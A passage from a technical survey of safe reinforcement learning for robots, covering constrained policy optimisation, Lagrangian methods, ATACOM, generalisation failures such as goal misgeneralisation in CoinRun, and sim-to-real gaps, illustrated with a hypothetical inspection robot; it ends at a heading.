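Lagrangian training aims to meet the budget by the end. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to meet it, or nearly, and designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) for that purpose. At each update, CPO looks for the best new policy that is close to the old one and has a predicted cost within the budget:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \rho$$

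Here $\pi_k$ is the old policy, $J_c$ is its expected discounted cost, and $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages for reward and cost. $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's, averaged over states. The limit $\rho$ on that difference defines the trust region, within which the predictions should be reliable.

The predicted cost uses the new policy's actions but only the states that the old policy visited. If the new policy turns left where the old one turned right, it may meet people whom the old one never met, and the prediction leaves them out. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

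$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\rho}\;\gamma\, m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $m$ is the size of the new policy's expected cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With $\rho$ = 0.01 and $\gamma$ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400$m$. A cost of 0 or 1 per step cannot add up to more than 100 after discounting, so once $m$ reaches 0.07 the bound permits anything. The proof therefore explains why small steps help but gives little assurance about any one of them.

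For a neural network, even this update is too expensive to solve exactly. CPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations around the present parameters $\theta_k$, and the trust region with a quadratic one:

$$\max_\theta \; g^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\hat C - d) + b^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12 (\theta-\theta_k)^\top H (\theta-\theta_k) \le \rho$$

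The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the estimated gradients of reward and cost, $H$ is the curvature of the divergence, and $\hat C$ is now the measured discounted cost. The algorithm shortens the step until the constraint holds on the sampled data. If no step inside the trust region would meet the budget, it takes a recovery step chosen only to lower the cost. Violations still occur because the linear approximations are inexact and the samples are noisy. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state, which offset nearly all of the error in their tests.

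Those tests used a point robot, a quadruped and a simple humanoid. In one task the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower strip, and in another it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, whereas the Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. A fixed penalty did worse than either. With a penalty weight of 1, the circling quadruped incurred enormous costs, and with a weight of 5 it never earned any reward.

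When a newly initialised policy far exceeds the constraint limit, a single update cannot make it safe, so Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, require only that each update makes the policy safer. Their method first computes an improved policy that is not restricted to what a network can represent and is guaranteed to be closer to the safe set. It then trains the network to copy that policy. They report more stable early training and results comparable to or better than those of carefully tuned baselines.

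### Safety Gym and later benchmarks

CPO lost its lead in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which compared the methods on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym. A point robot, a small car or a quadruped has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, while avoiding marked areas, fragile objects and moving obstacles. The layout changes at the start of each episode. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, with three training runs each, as fractions of unconstrained PPO's score. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, also uses a trust region.

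| Method | Return | Cost above budget at the end | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO kept more than three quarters of the return, but also more than half of the excess cost. The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget but lost most of the return. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks its constraint below every policy that meets it, and by that rule the Lagrangian methods won easily. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a summary of the work, called them "surprisingly better than CPO". Achiam had led the CPO work, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the result. The harder and more varied tasks may account for some of the reversal. Even the Lagrangian methods incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost during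 training, which would be far too much for real robots.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have moved on to successors such as Safety-Gymnasium, which added tasks with speed limits, and *GUARD* (2023), which builds on Safety Gym. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* tests the cost of policies but does not cover safe exploration during training.

Results on the newer tasks do not support a simple ranking of methods. In tests for *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a method that gives more weight to rare high costs, Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO stayed above the cost limit, and CPO was close to the limit or above it. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports the share of episodes without any violation on seven tasks, which ranged from 45 to 86 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian and from 33 to 89 per cent for TRPO-Lagrangian. Neither is good enough for use near people, though this test is stricter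 than the limit on average cost that both methods are designed to meet.

A high share of episodes without violations may also mean that the robot barely attempts its task. On the point robot's goal task in *SB-TRPO*, TRPO-Lagrangian had no violations in 79 per cent of episodes, compared with 47 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian, but its reward was 0.11, compared with 2.8 for PPO-Lagrangian.

Some recent methods do better at keeping violations low and returns high. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violation rates below 0.5 per cent on a car and a quadruped task, with returns close to those of the best baseline. On a racing-car task, keeping violations low reduced the method's return. The researchers behind each of these comparisons were proposing a rival method, and the settings they chose for the older methods can affect the results,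 so a team should rerun the baselines on its own task.

### Robust safe gradient flow

The most relevant recent evidence for robots comes from Mestres and colleagues, whose humanoid and drone policies ran on hardware after training in simulation. Their method, robust safe gradient flow, takes the step that PPO proposes and corrects it if it would raise the cost too much. Write $\xi_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ for the proposed direction in parameter space and $V$ for the expected cost minus its allowance, so that $V \le 0$ means the policy is acceptable. At each update, the program solves

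$$\min_\xi \; \tfrac12 \|\xi - \xi_{\mathrm{PPO}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha V + \nabla V^\top \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0$$

and moves the parameters a fraction $h$ of the way along $\xi$. The middle term of the constraint predicts how the step changes the cost. The last term is a margin for error in that prediction, and grows with the length of the step. The first term depends on how much room is left. If the policy is well within its limit, the step may use up a small part of the room, and if the policy is over the limit, the step has to bring the cost down.

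For example, suppose a network has two parameters and only the first affects the cost, with $\nabla V$ = (1, 0) and $\beta$ = 1. PPO's update direction is (0.5, 0.5). If the policy is exactly at its limit, the nearest permitted direction is (−0.05, 0.32). This correction removes the part of the step that would have raised the cost and keeps most of the rest. If the policy is below its limit ($\alpha V$ = −0.5), the nearest permitted direction is (0.34, 0.45), which is much closer to PPO's. An exact formula gives the solution, so the program needs no inner optimisation, even for a large network. If no direction satisfies the constraint, the program steps in the direction that lowers the cost.

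This constrained method kept a Unitree G1 humanoid within its height limits as it squatted and crawled. Mestres and colleagues also used it to teach the G1 to walk and to train a small Crazyflie drone to avoid obstacles. They set the allowed probability of a violation in an episode at 10 per cent for the humanoid and 5 per cent for the drone. Compared with ordinary PPO, the method produced a walking policy with substantially fewer violations and a similar final reward. On the drone, it kept violations low throughout training and achieved a return comparable to that of PPO with safety penalties.

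The comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian covered only squatting. The method beat CPO on both safety and reward, and beat PPO-Lagrangian on safety with nearly the same reward. A reward penalty also did well on this task, but only with the right weight. This fits the quadruped result, where raising the weight from 1 to 5 changed the robot from reckless to useless. For a single task with a simulator that needs little compute, trying a handful of weights is still reasonable.

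The paper plots violation rates, averaged over five training runs, without stating them as numbers. A reader can see which method was safer but has no rate for the squatting policy to cite to a safety assessor.

Mestres and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the violation stays below a bound throughout training if the first policy is safe, and shrinks towards that bound if it is not. They acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the theorem's assumptions. They used fewer episodes and larger steps than it requires, their estimates have biases of unknown size, and they tightened the crawling limit from 0.3 to 0.2 m during training. They add that the safety they observed was better than the theorem guarantees.

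The squatting experiment used far fewer episodes per update than the theorem requires. That requirement grows with the number of network parameters, and the squatting network has more than 160,000. If every component of the gradient estimate lay between −1 and 1, keeping the error within 0.1 with 99.9 per cent confidence would take over 600 million episodes per update. The experiment used 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, or about 200 episodes' worth.

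Even if the assumptions held, the guarantee would be weak. With the squatting task's settings, the proof guarantees the removal of only about 6 per cent of an unsafe initial policy's violation over the roughly 6,000 updates of training. Discounting at 0.99 also loosens the 10 per cent limit by the factor of 30 calculated earlier, which leaves no effective limit. The evidence for this method therefore comes from the experiments, and only one task compares it with other constrained methods.

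### Confining the actions with ATACOM

The methods above all learn about the constraint by breaking it in simulation. ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) uses what engineers already know about the robot to rule out unsafe motions from the first episode. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), its developers explain the idea using a point on a sphere, which never leaves the surface if it always moves along it.

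Most safety limits are inequalities, $k(s) \le 0$, and do not describe a surface. ATACOM turns each one into an equation by adding a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$, which measures how much room is left:

$$k(s) + \mu = 0$$

The robot's state and the slack together must now stay on a surface. A mathematical layer between the policy and the robot converts each action into a motion along that surface.

Suppose the inspection robot must keep at least a metre from a storage tank, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that its policy commands its walking speed directly. The slack $\mu$ is the distance to the tank minus one metre. In a simple version of ATACOM, the layer multiplies the requested speed towards the tank by

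$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}, \qquad q = e^{\mu} - 1$$

A requested approach speed of 1.5 m/s is reduced to 1.48 m/s with 2 m of slack, 0.82 m/s with 0.5 m, and 0.16 m/s with 0.1 m. At the limit the robot stops approaching, but it can still walk sideways around the tank at full speed. The complete method also cancels any uncommanded motion that would carry the robot over the limit, and pulls the robot back if it has crossed it.

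But the same factor applies when the robot turns round. With 0.1 m of slack, a robot that tries to back away at 1.5 m/s is also slowed to 0.16 m/s, so it stays longer where it is least safe. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their version, ATACOM-DC, calculates which limits an action would bring the robot closer to and applies the layer only for those. The robot could then retreat at the full 1.5 m/s.

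They tested it in simulation on a robot arm that plays air hockey, a simpler flat version of the game, and a drone that follows a moving target around a pillar. Over 15 training runs per experiment, the directional version learned faster than the original and usually ended with better results. Both had close to zero violations. The directional version had somewhat more in the first stage of training, when its greater freedom of movement let the robot explore more, and generally the same number or fewer later. In the full air-hockey task, faster strokes caused small violations because the model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

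Some violations remain even with a perfect model, because the mathematics assumes continuous control, whereas a digital controller holds each action until the next decision. The inspection robot travels up to 3 cm between decisions, so a motion that starts along a curved surface ends slightly off it. Deciding more often reduces the error.

The larger restriction is the model ATACOM needs, which includes equations for how the robot responds to commands and a formula for each constraint and its derivatives. It also cannot generally satisfy more active constraints than the robot has independent ways to move. The method works well for joint limits and fixed obstacles, but not for people, because the robot cannot control them. Its developers say it does not ensure long-term safety, and compare the problem to prey that evades each predator in turn but is still trapped by the pack. A later variant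 learns the constraint from data, but violates it while learning.

The layer also has to stay in place after training. The policy learned to act through it, and without it a request for 1.5 m/s beside the tank would reach the legs unchanged. In this respect ATACOM resembles the control barrier functions that engineers use to check actions at run time.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What engineers add | Violations during training | Violations at the end | Knowledge of the robot needed |
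|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | A cost network and a one-line update | Frequent, with swings around the budget | Near the budget in Safety Gym, above it in some later tests | None beyond the simulator |
| CPO | A more complex optimiser | Few in the 2017 tests, many in Safety Gym | Well over budget in Safety Gym | None beyond the simulator |
| Robust safe gradient flow | A cost network and a correction to each PPO step | Low throughout on the drone | Fewer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on one task | None beyond the simulator |
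| ATACOM | A layer that stays on the robot | Close to zero in simulation | Close to zero in simulation | Equations of motion and of each constraint |

Violations during training do no harm in simulation, so the inspection robot's team can tolerate the swings in cost that Lagrangian methods produce. PPO-Lagrangian with the extra control terms is a sensible place to start because it takes little effort to try. A few runs with fixed penalties would show whether the added complexity is worthwhile. If the cost does not settle, robust safe gradient flow is the most promising alternative, though the team should repeat the comparison on its own walking task. ATACOM suits the joint limits and the fixed equipment in the plant. It almost never violates constraints, which matters much more if the robot is to learn on hardware, where each violation can break something.

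CPO is harder to recommend as a first choice than a Lagrangian method because it takes more work to implement, and its main appeal, safety at every update, did not hold in Safety Gym.

All of these methods limit constraint violations in the training environment, which does not guarantee the same limit in deployment. Lagrangian methods, CPO and robust safe gradient flow measure violations in simulated episodes, and ATACOM relies on equations that engineers wrote from their understanding of the robot. If the simulator contains only dry concrete, a policy that averages 10 unsafe steps there might average 60 on wet tiles. The Lagrange multiplier would not reflect this difference, because it was adjusted using only violations on dry concrete.

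## Why policies fail in environments they were not trained in

A robot's policy might average 10 unsafe steps per episode on dry concrete and 60 on wet tiles. These are two environments from a family that shares the same robot and task. The environments differ in conditions that stay fixed during an episode, such as the grip of the floor, the load on the robot's back, the layout of the aisles and the clothes people wear. Researchers call these conditions the context. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) defines the generalisation performance of a policy trained on a sample of contexts as its expected return over the whole family.

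A safety team needs the same comparison for cost. If $J_r$ is the expected total reward and $J_c$ the expected total cost, there are two gaps to measure:

$$\text{reward gap} = J_r(\text{training}) - J_r(\text{new}), \qquad \text{cost gap} = J_c(\text{new}) - J_c(\text{training})$$

For both the reward gap and the cost gap, a positive number means that the policy does worse in the new contexts. On wet tiles, the inspection robot's cost gap is 50 unsafe steps per episode, regardless of how its reward changes.

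### Inside and outside the training range

If the simulator draws a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8 for each training episode, a floor at 0.53 may be new to the policy, but handling it only requires interpolating between floors the policy has trained on. Wet tiles at 0.1 require extrapolation, and training gives much less reason to expect the policy to cope with them. When several factors vary, a context can fall within the training range for each factor and still be unlike anything in training. For example, a robot that has trained on damp floors, but carried heavy loads only on dry ones, has no experience of carrying a heavy load on a damp floor.

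*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) reports an early controlled comparison. It used three versions of each of six simulated control tasks, including one in which a one-legged hopper had to travel 20 metres. The hopper's joint friction was always 0.8 in the fixed version and was drawn from 0.5 to 1.1 for each episode in the random version. In the extreme version, it fell between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4, and motor power and body density were also outside their usual ranges. Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes, and the table gives success rates over 1,000 test episodes.

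| Training method and task | Fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all six tasks | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| A2C (a simpler actor–critic method), all six tasks | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| EPOpt with PPO, all six tasks | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| PPO, hopper only | 86% | 40% | 10% |

The interpolation column gives scores for policies trained and tested on the random version of each environment. The extrapolation column combines three tests in which the training and test versions differed. EPOpt, which learns mainly from the worst tenth of its episodes, nearly doubled the hopper's interpolation score but did worse than plain PPO on three of the six tasks.

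The hopper's 40 per cent shows that PPO had not learned one policy that worked across the range. It is not strictly a generalisation gap, because training and testing drew from the same range. More training might have helped, because 15,000 episodes is about an eightieth of what the squatting humanoid in the previous section used. More episodes from the same range would help less in the extreme version, where the policy has to act in conditions that were absent from its training.

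### Memorised environments

A robot trained in 100 simulated plant layouts can score well without learning to avoid obstacles in general. The view from the starting point identifies the layout, and a large network can store a route for each one, but none of those routes fits a new layout.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a video game called CoinRun to measure this effect. A character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so the researchers could choose how many levels a policy trained on. They trained every policy with PPO for 256 million steps and tested it on new levels from the same generator.

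| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Larger network: training levels | Larger network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |

Policies trained on 100 levels scored almost perfectly on those levels but failed on one in three new ones. Training on more levels improved performance on new ones, and since the amount of training was constant, the improvement came from the variety of levels. Penalising large network weights and randomly masking parts of the image also narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and new ones, but taking random actions during training helped more. On a maze task, the gap was still about 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes.

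The same group extended the test to the 16 Procgen games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). Closing the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In one experiment, the policies always played the same levels in the same order, and in most games they became competent at the first several. When the researchers shuffled the levels, almost nothing the policies had learned carried over. A robotics team that always uses one fixed obstacle course could likewise mistake progress on that course for general skill.

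These are games played from images, so the level counts do not apply to robots. A walking policy that senses only its joints and body motion has far less to memorise, especially if the simulator changes the physics every episode. The inspection robot's steering is at greater risk of memorising its training environments because it depends on camera images and aisle layouts.

### Cues that coincided with success

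Every person in the robot's simulator wears an orange safety vest. A policy that keeps a metre away from orange vests therefore scores exactly the same in training as one that keeps a metre away from people. When a visitor in a grey coat walks into the plant, a robot that has learned to avoid vests still walks well and reaches its gauge, but it passes 30 cm from the visitor.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy earns little reward in a new environment because it competently does something else that was correlated with reward in training. "Goal" here describes the policy's behaviour. Under the formal definition, the policy's path through the new environment must be more probable if the policy is maximising some reward function than if it is an arbitrary, unoptimised program. A robot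 that slips and falls on wet tiles has failed differently, because it no longer acts competently.

In a well-known experiment, researchers trained PPO policies on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the policies still dodged the monsters but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, since only the coin earned points.

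A success rate can hide a policy's failure to pursue its intended goal. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the policy collected the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a program that only moved right, with random jumps and drops, collected it in 55.5 per cent because the coin often lay in the way. A tester should therefore compare a robot's success rate with that of a controller that ignores the goal.

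Varied training environments help only if they separate the cue from the goal. Training on thousands of different CoinRun levels did not prevent the failure, but placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of them greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that policies trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the target had always been in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that policies kept using its location as a cue until the region where it could appear during training was quite large.

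Which of two cues a policy follows can also be hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The reward was equally consistent with colour and shape, so the preference came from the network and the training method. The inspection robot's team can therefore list what people, gauges and hazards have in common in the simulator, and break each of those regularities in some episodes.

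### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar states

During training on dry concrete, a robot's foot rarely slides more than a centimetre, so the policy gets almost no practice with a leg 10 cm out of place. If the foot slides that far on a damp patch, training has done little to shape the policy's next action. Such errors compound, as the first section described, so much depends on whether the policy can recover.

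Assume that the robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of a misstep at each decision. If it always recovers by the next decision, it spends an average of 0.5 of its 500 steps in trouble. If it never recovers, the average is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{500} \big(1 - 0.999^t\big) \approx 107$$

A robot that can recover from a misstep and one that cannot have the same chance of making one, and both make at least one in about 39 per cent of episodes. However, the robot that cannot recover spends over 200 times as long in trouble as the one that can.

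A policy trained by imitation is especially likely to have trouble recovering from bad positions, because skilled demonstrators seldom get into them and so seldom show how to get out. A policy trained by reinforcement learning does better at first, because it stumbles often while unskilled and learns to recover. But as it improves, it stops visiting those states, and a new floor can cause slides that never occurred in training. Engineers can keep the policy practising recovery by starting some training episodes from awkward postures and pushing the simulated robot at random moments.

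### When the robot cannot tell which floor it is on

A robot's camera image may contain enough information to distinguish dry concrete from wet tiles, but the robot may not have had enough training to tell them apart. Ghosh and colleagues show that even when the sensors capture the full state, the policy has to act as though part of it were hidden, because limited training leaves several versions of the environment possible.

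In one example from the literature, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo with an unfamiliar map, looking through windows is the better strategy unless the robot reads more than 95 per cent of new maps correctly.

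The inspection robot faces a similar choice when the floor could be either dry concrete ($\mu$ = 0.6) or wet tiles ($\mu$ = 0.1). The gauge it must reach is 3 metres away. It loses one point per decision, and a fall brings its total to −1,000. At 1.5 m/s, it reaches the gauge in 100 decisions on the concrete but falls on the tiles. At 0.43 m/s, it stays upright on both floors but needs 349 decisions. It can also use 10 decisions to drag a foot and test the grip before choosing its speed.

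| What the robot does | Dry concrete | Wet tiles | Average if one floor in five is wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks at 1.5 m/s | −100 | −1,000 | −280 |
| Walks at 0.43 m/s | −349 | −349 | −349 |
| Drags a foot, then chooses a speed | −110 | −359 | −160 |
| Reads the floor from the camera without error | −100 | −349 | −150 |

In a simulator with only two floor textures, the policy soon learns to tell wet floors from dry ones without error, so the foot test only loses it 10 points. In a plant with tiles of another colour, the camera is less reliable. If the policy mistakes more than 8 per cent of wet floors for dry ones, using the foot test scores better on average. The policy would never learn this in the original simulator, where the test always lowers its score.

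Ghosh and colleagues call the underlying problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, one in which the policy sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from lack of knowledge. Let $D$ be everything that training revealed, and $P(M|D)$ the probability that $M$ is the true environment given that evidence. At the start of each episode, the process draws an $M$ from this distribution and keeps it fixed and hidden. If the probabilities assumed before training were right, the expected return on a new environment is

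$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

The best policy for this average can differ from the best policy for any single environment. A robot that knew whether the floor was wet or dry would skip the foot test, but the test is the best choice for a robot that does not know. The test also requires memory, because the robot must keep using what it felt during the slide after the foot has stopped. Without memory, the best policy generally has to act partly at random. SAC's bonus for random actions is no substitute for this randomness, because the amount it adds does not depend on what the robot is unsure about. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such general-purpose randomness can do arbitrarily badly.

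LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with the combined policy. With 200 training levels, it clearly beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below the untrained policy's, a decline that LEEP avoided. The researchers who developed LEEP describe it as a crude approximation, and the evidence for it comes from games.

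A policy with the highest average return can still be unsafe. If only 1 per cent of floors are wet, walking fast scores −109 on average and the foot test scores about −112, so the best-scoring policy skips the test and falls in one episode in 100, or about 29 times in an eight-hour shift. A team that finds this unacceptable still needs a constraint.

### Robot arms in altered scenes

In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) trained SAC policies for a robot arm in a digital twin, a simulation that cameras keep matched to the real workspace. The arm had to reach a cube without touching an obstacle. A policy trained with random cube positions and a small obstacle collided when the researchers substituted a larger obstacle. After further training with the larger obstacle, six policies from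 separate runs succeeded in every test episode.

The researchers then changed the simulated scene in three ways. They added a pillar on the path the policies took, put a tall box in the pillar's place, or moved the goal by about 19 cm without changing the obstacle. Each of the six policies failed all 100 episodes in each altered scene. A scripted route reached the goal in all three scenes without the gripper touching anything, so the tasks were possible.

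The zero success rates are less precise than they look, because each policy's 100 episodes may amount to a single trial. The policies acted without randomness in a fixed scene, and the average success rates across the study are nearly all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each policy either passed or failed all its episodes. Six separately trained policies still failed in three scenes, but the researchers had put an extra obstacle in the way in two of them. The result shows that a policy can score perfectly in one scene and fail completely in a nearby one, but it does not provide an estimate of how often a policy would fail across the changes that normally occur in a workshop.

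More training did not reliably restore performance. After further SAC training in the altered scenes, average success was 0 per cent with the pillar, 17 per cent with the box and 67 per cent with the moved goal. Adding demonstrations helped in some scenes, but the best way to use them differed between scenes.

Larger policies trained on far more data also lose performance in new scenes. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested policies for a two-armed robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. The results show which visual changes make a camera-based policy perform worse. They are not evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because these policies learned by imitating demonstrations that human operators gave by remote control over 12 months.

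One team tested robot policies by laying a coloured cloth in the scene, adding a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or asking the robot to handle an unfamiliar object. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the toys reduced performance least, the cloth reduced it more, and the unfamiliar object reduced it most. This ranking came first from a video model that predicted what the cameras would show, and trials on real robots then supported it. The ranking applies only to these particular changes. A dark room might reduce performance more than a red cloth, and a toy in front of the gripper might reduce it more than a toy beside the gripper.

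In many of the failures with new objects, the robot moved competently but towards the wrong object. When asked to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a familiar banana. This resembles CoinRun, where the agent ran past the coin after it was moved.

### Whether safety generalises as well as task success

A policy trained against a budget often uses nearly all of it, because doing so allows more reward. If the inspection robot averages 24 unsafe steps in training with a budget of 25, a 5 per cent rise in cost breaks the constraint, while a 5 per cent fall in reward may go unnoticed. But a robot that falls over in an empty corridor or refuses to move in a strange room can have a lower cost than in training. The cost gap can therefore be larger than the reward gap, smaller or negative, and task success does not reliably indicate which.

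The most direct measurements come from simulated diabetes care. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies to recommend insulin doses and meals under safety constraints. They trained each policy on one virtual patient and then tested it on nine others of the same age group and diabetes type. They mainly measured the share of time blood glucose stayed in the target range and a risk index that gives extra weight to dangerously low glucose.

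| Method | Time in range: training patient | Time in range: new patients | Risk index: training patient | Risk index: new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87% | 77% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85% | 75% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 83% | 74% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO (a variant of CPO) | 37% | 39% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The researchers give a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. Seven of the eight methods they tested met both requirements on the training patient, but none of the seven met either on new patients. The eighth, PCPO, had almost no gap between training and new patients because it was already failing in training. A small gap is therefore reassuring only when the training result is good. With PPO-Lagrangian, time outside the safe range rose from about 15 per cent on the training patient to about 25 per cent on new patients.

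The test was severe because one patient is a very narrow training set. It also lengthened episodes from one day to seven, and the published comparison does not separate the effect of this change from the effect of a new patient. The comparison also cannot show whether safety generalises worse than task success, because keeping glucose in range is both the task and the safety requirement.

Kwon and colleagues argue that medicine is harder than robotics in this respect, because a patient's metabolism is hidden, whereas changes in a robot, such as a change in size, are often visible. The contrast is weaker than they suggest for the inspection robot, because floor friction and joint wear are also hidden and the robot has to infer them from its own movement.

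The robot-arm studies also don't establish how much more often policies violate safety constraints in unfamiliar environments. Sun and colleagues counted an episode as a success only if the arm reached the goal safely, so a score of zero could reflect collisions, missed goals or both. The Gemini Robotics Team looked for unsafe behaviour by editing hazards such as sharp objects into scenes, and reproduced some of its findings on real robots. However, these are individual examples, with no comparable rate of unsafe behaviour for ordinary scenes. Kwon and colleagues note that research on generalisation has mostly measured reward, so a robotics team should expect to measure for itself how constraint violations differ between training and new environments.

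### Finding the cause

To diagnose why a policy fails, the tester freezes it and measures its baseline performance on the training environments. The tester then runs it in new environments from the same generator to check whether it memorised the training ones. Next, the tester changes one factor at a time, from inside the training range to well beyond it. Starting positions and people's movements should stay the same across conditions, so that any difference in results comes from the factor under test. The tester records task reward and safety cost separately for every run.

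The invented results below illustrate how different causes of failure produce different patterns in the inspection robot's tests. The robot is allowed up to 25 unsafe steps.

| Test | Episodes that reach the gauge | Mean unsafe steps | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training layouts | 98% | 10 | – |
| New layouts from the same generator | 71% | 13 | Memorised layouts |
| People without orange vests | 98% | 70 | Reliance on the vests |
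| One sideways push per episode | 66% | 12 | Too little practice at recovering |
| Wet tiles | 80% | 60 | Unrecognised floor, or one too slippery for the policy |

A tester who recorded only whether the robot reached the gauge would conclude that the missing vests did no harm. The wet-tiles result has two possible causes, so it needs a further experiment. The team can train two policies on both floors and give only one the true friction as an input. If only the policy with the friction input meets the budget, the other lacks information, and memory or a foot test may help. If both fail, the robot probably has to go slower on wet tiles or stay off them.

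Tests that change one factor at a time miss failures that occur only when two factors change together. The inspection robot brakes from 1.5 m/s when a person is 1.3 m ahead, and must stop at least 1 m from them. If the friction coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.4, it stops 1.01 m away. If a slower camera instead delays braking by three decisions, it stops 1.02 m away. The robot passes both tests, but with both changes together it stops 0.92 m away and violates the constraint, even though neither change amplifies the effect of the other.

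Testing every pair of factors is practical in simulation. Ten factors with five values each give 45 pairs and 1,125 combinations of values. At 200 episodes per combination, 1,000 simulated robots running at real-time speed would finish in under 40 minutes. The same robots would need about 226 days to test every combination of all ten factors. The team therefore has to choose larger combinations by judgement, starting with factors that each used up much of the safety margin on their own. The number of episodes per condition depends on the failure rate the team needs to rule out.

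The test report should give results for the worst conditions as well as the average. The team can add conditions in which the policy fails to the next round of training, for instance through domain randomisation, or exclude them from the robot's permitted operating range. If the team adds them to training, it needs new conditions for the final test, because the policy may have overfitted to the old ones.

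## Moving from simulation to hardware with the constraint intact

A policy that meets its safety budget in a simulator can exceed it on the real robot, because the simulator and the robot respond differently to the same action. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) divides this sim-to-real gap into smaller gaps in physics, sensing, motors and system design. It distinguishes the sim-to-real gap from the performance gap, the difference between one policy's results in simulation and in reality. A robust policy can have a small performance gap even when the simulator is poor.

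Safety can get much worse while task performance hardly changes. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), researchers moved a drone policy from its training simulator to a more detailed one without retraining it. Over 100 flights, the penalty for poor velocity tracking changed by 13.2 per cent, but the drone's deepest incursion into an obstacle's boundary rose from an average of 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, with a worst case of 97.1 mm. The researchers suggest enlarging the obstacles during training to compensate. A robot arm may likewise place objects accurately on hardware while exceeding its force limits, according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026).

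### What simulators get wrong

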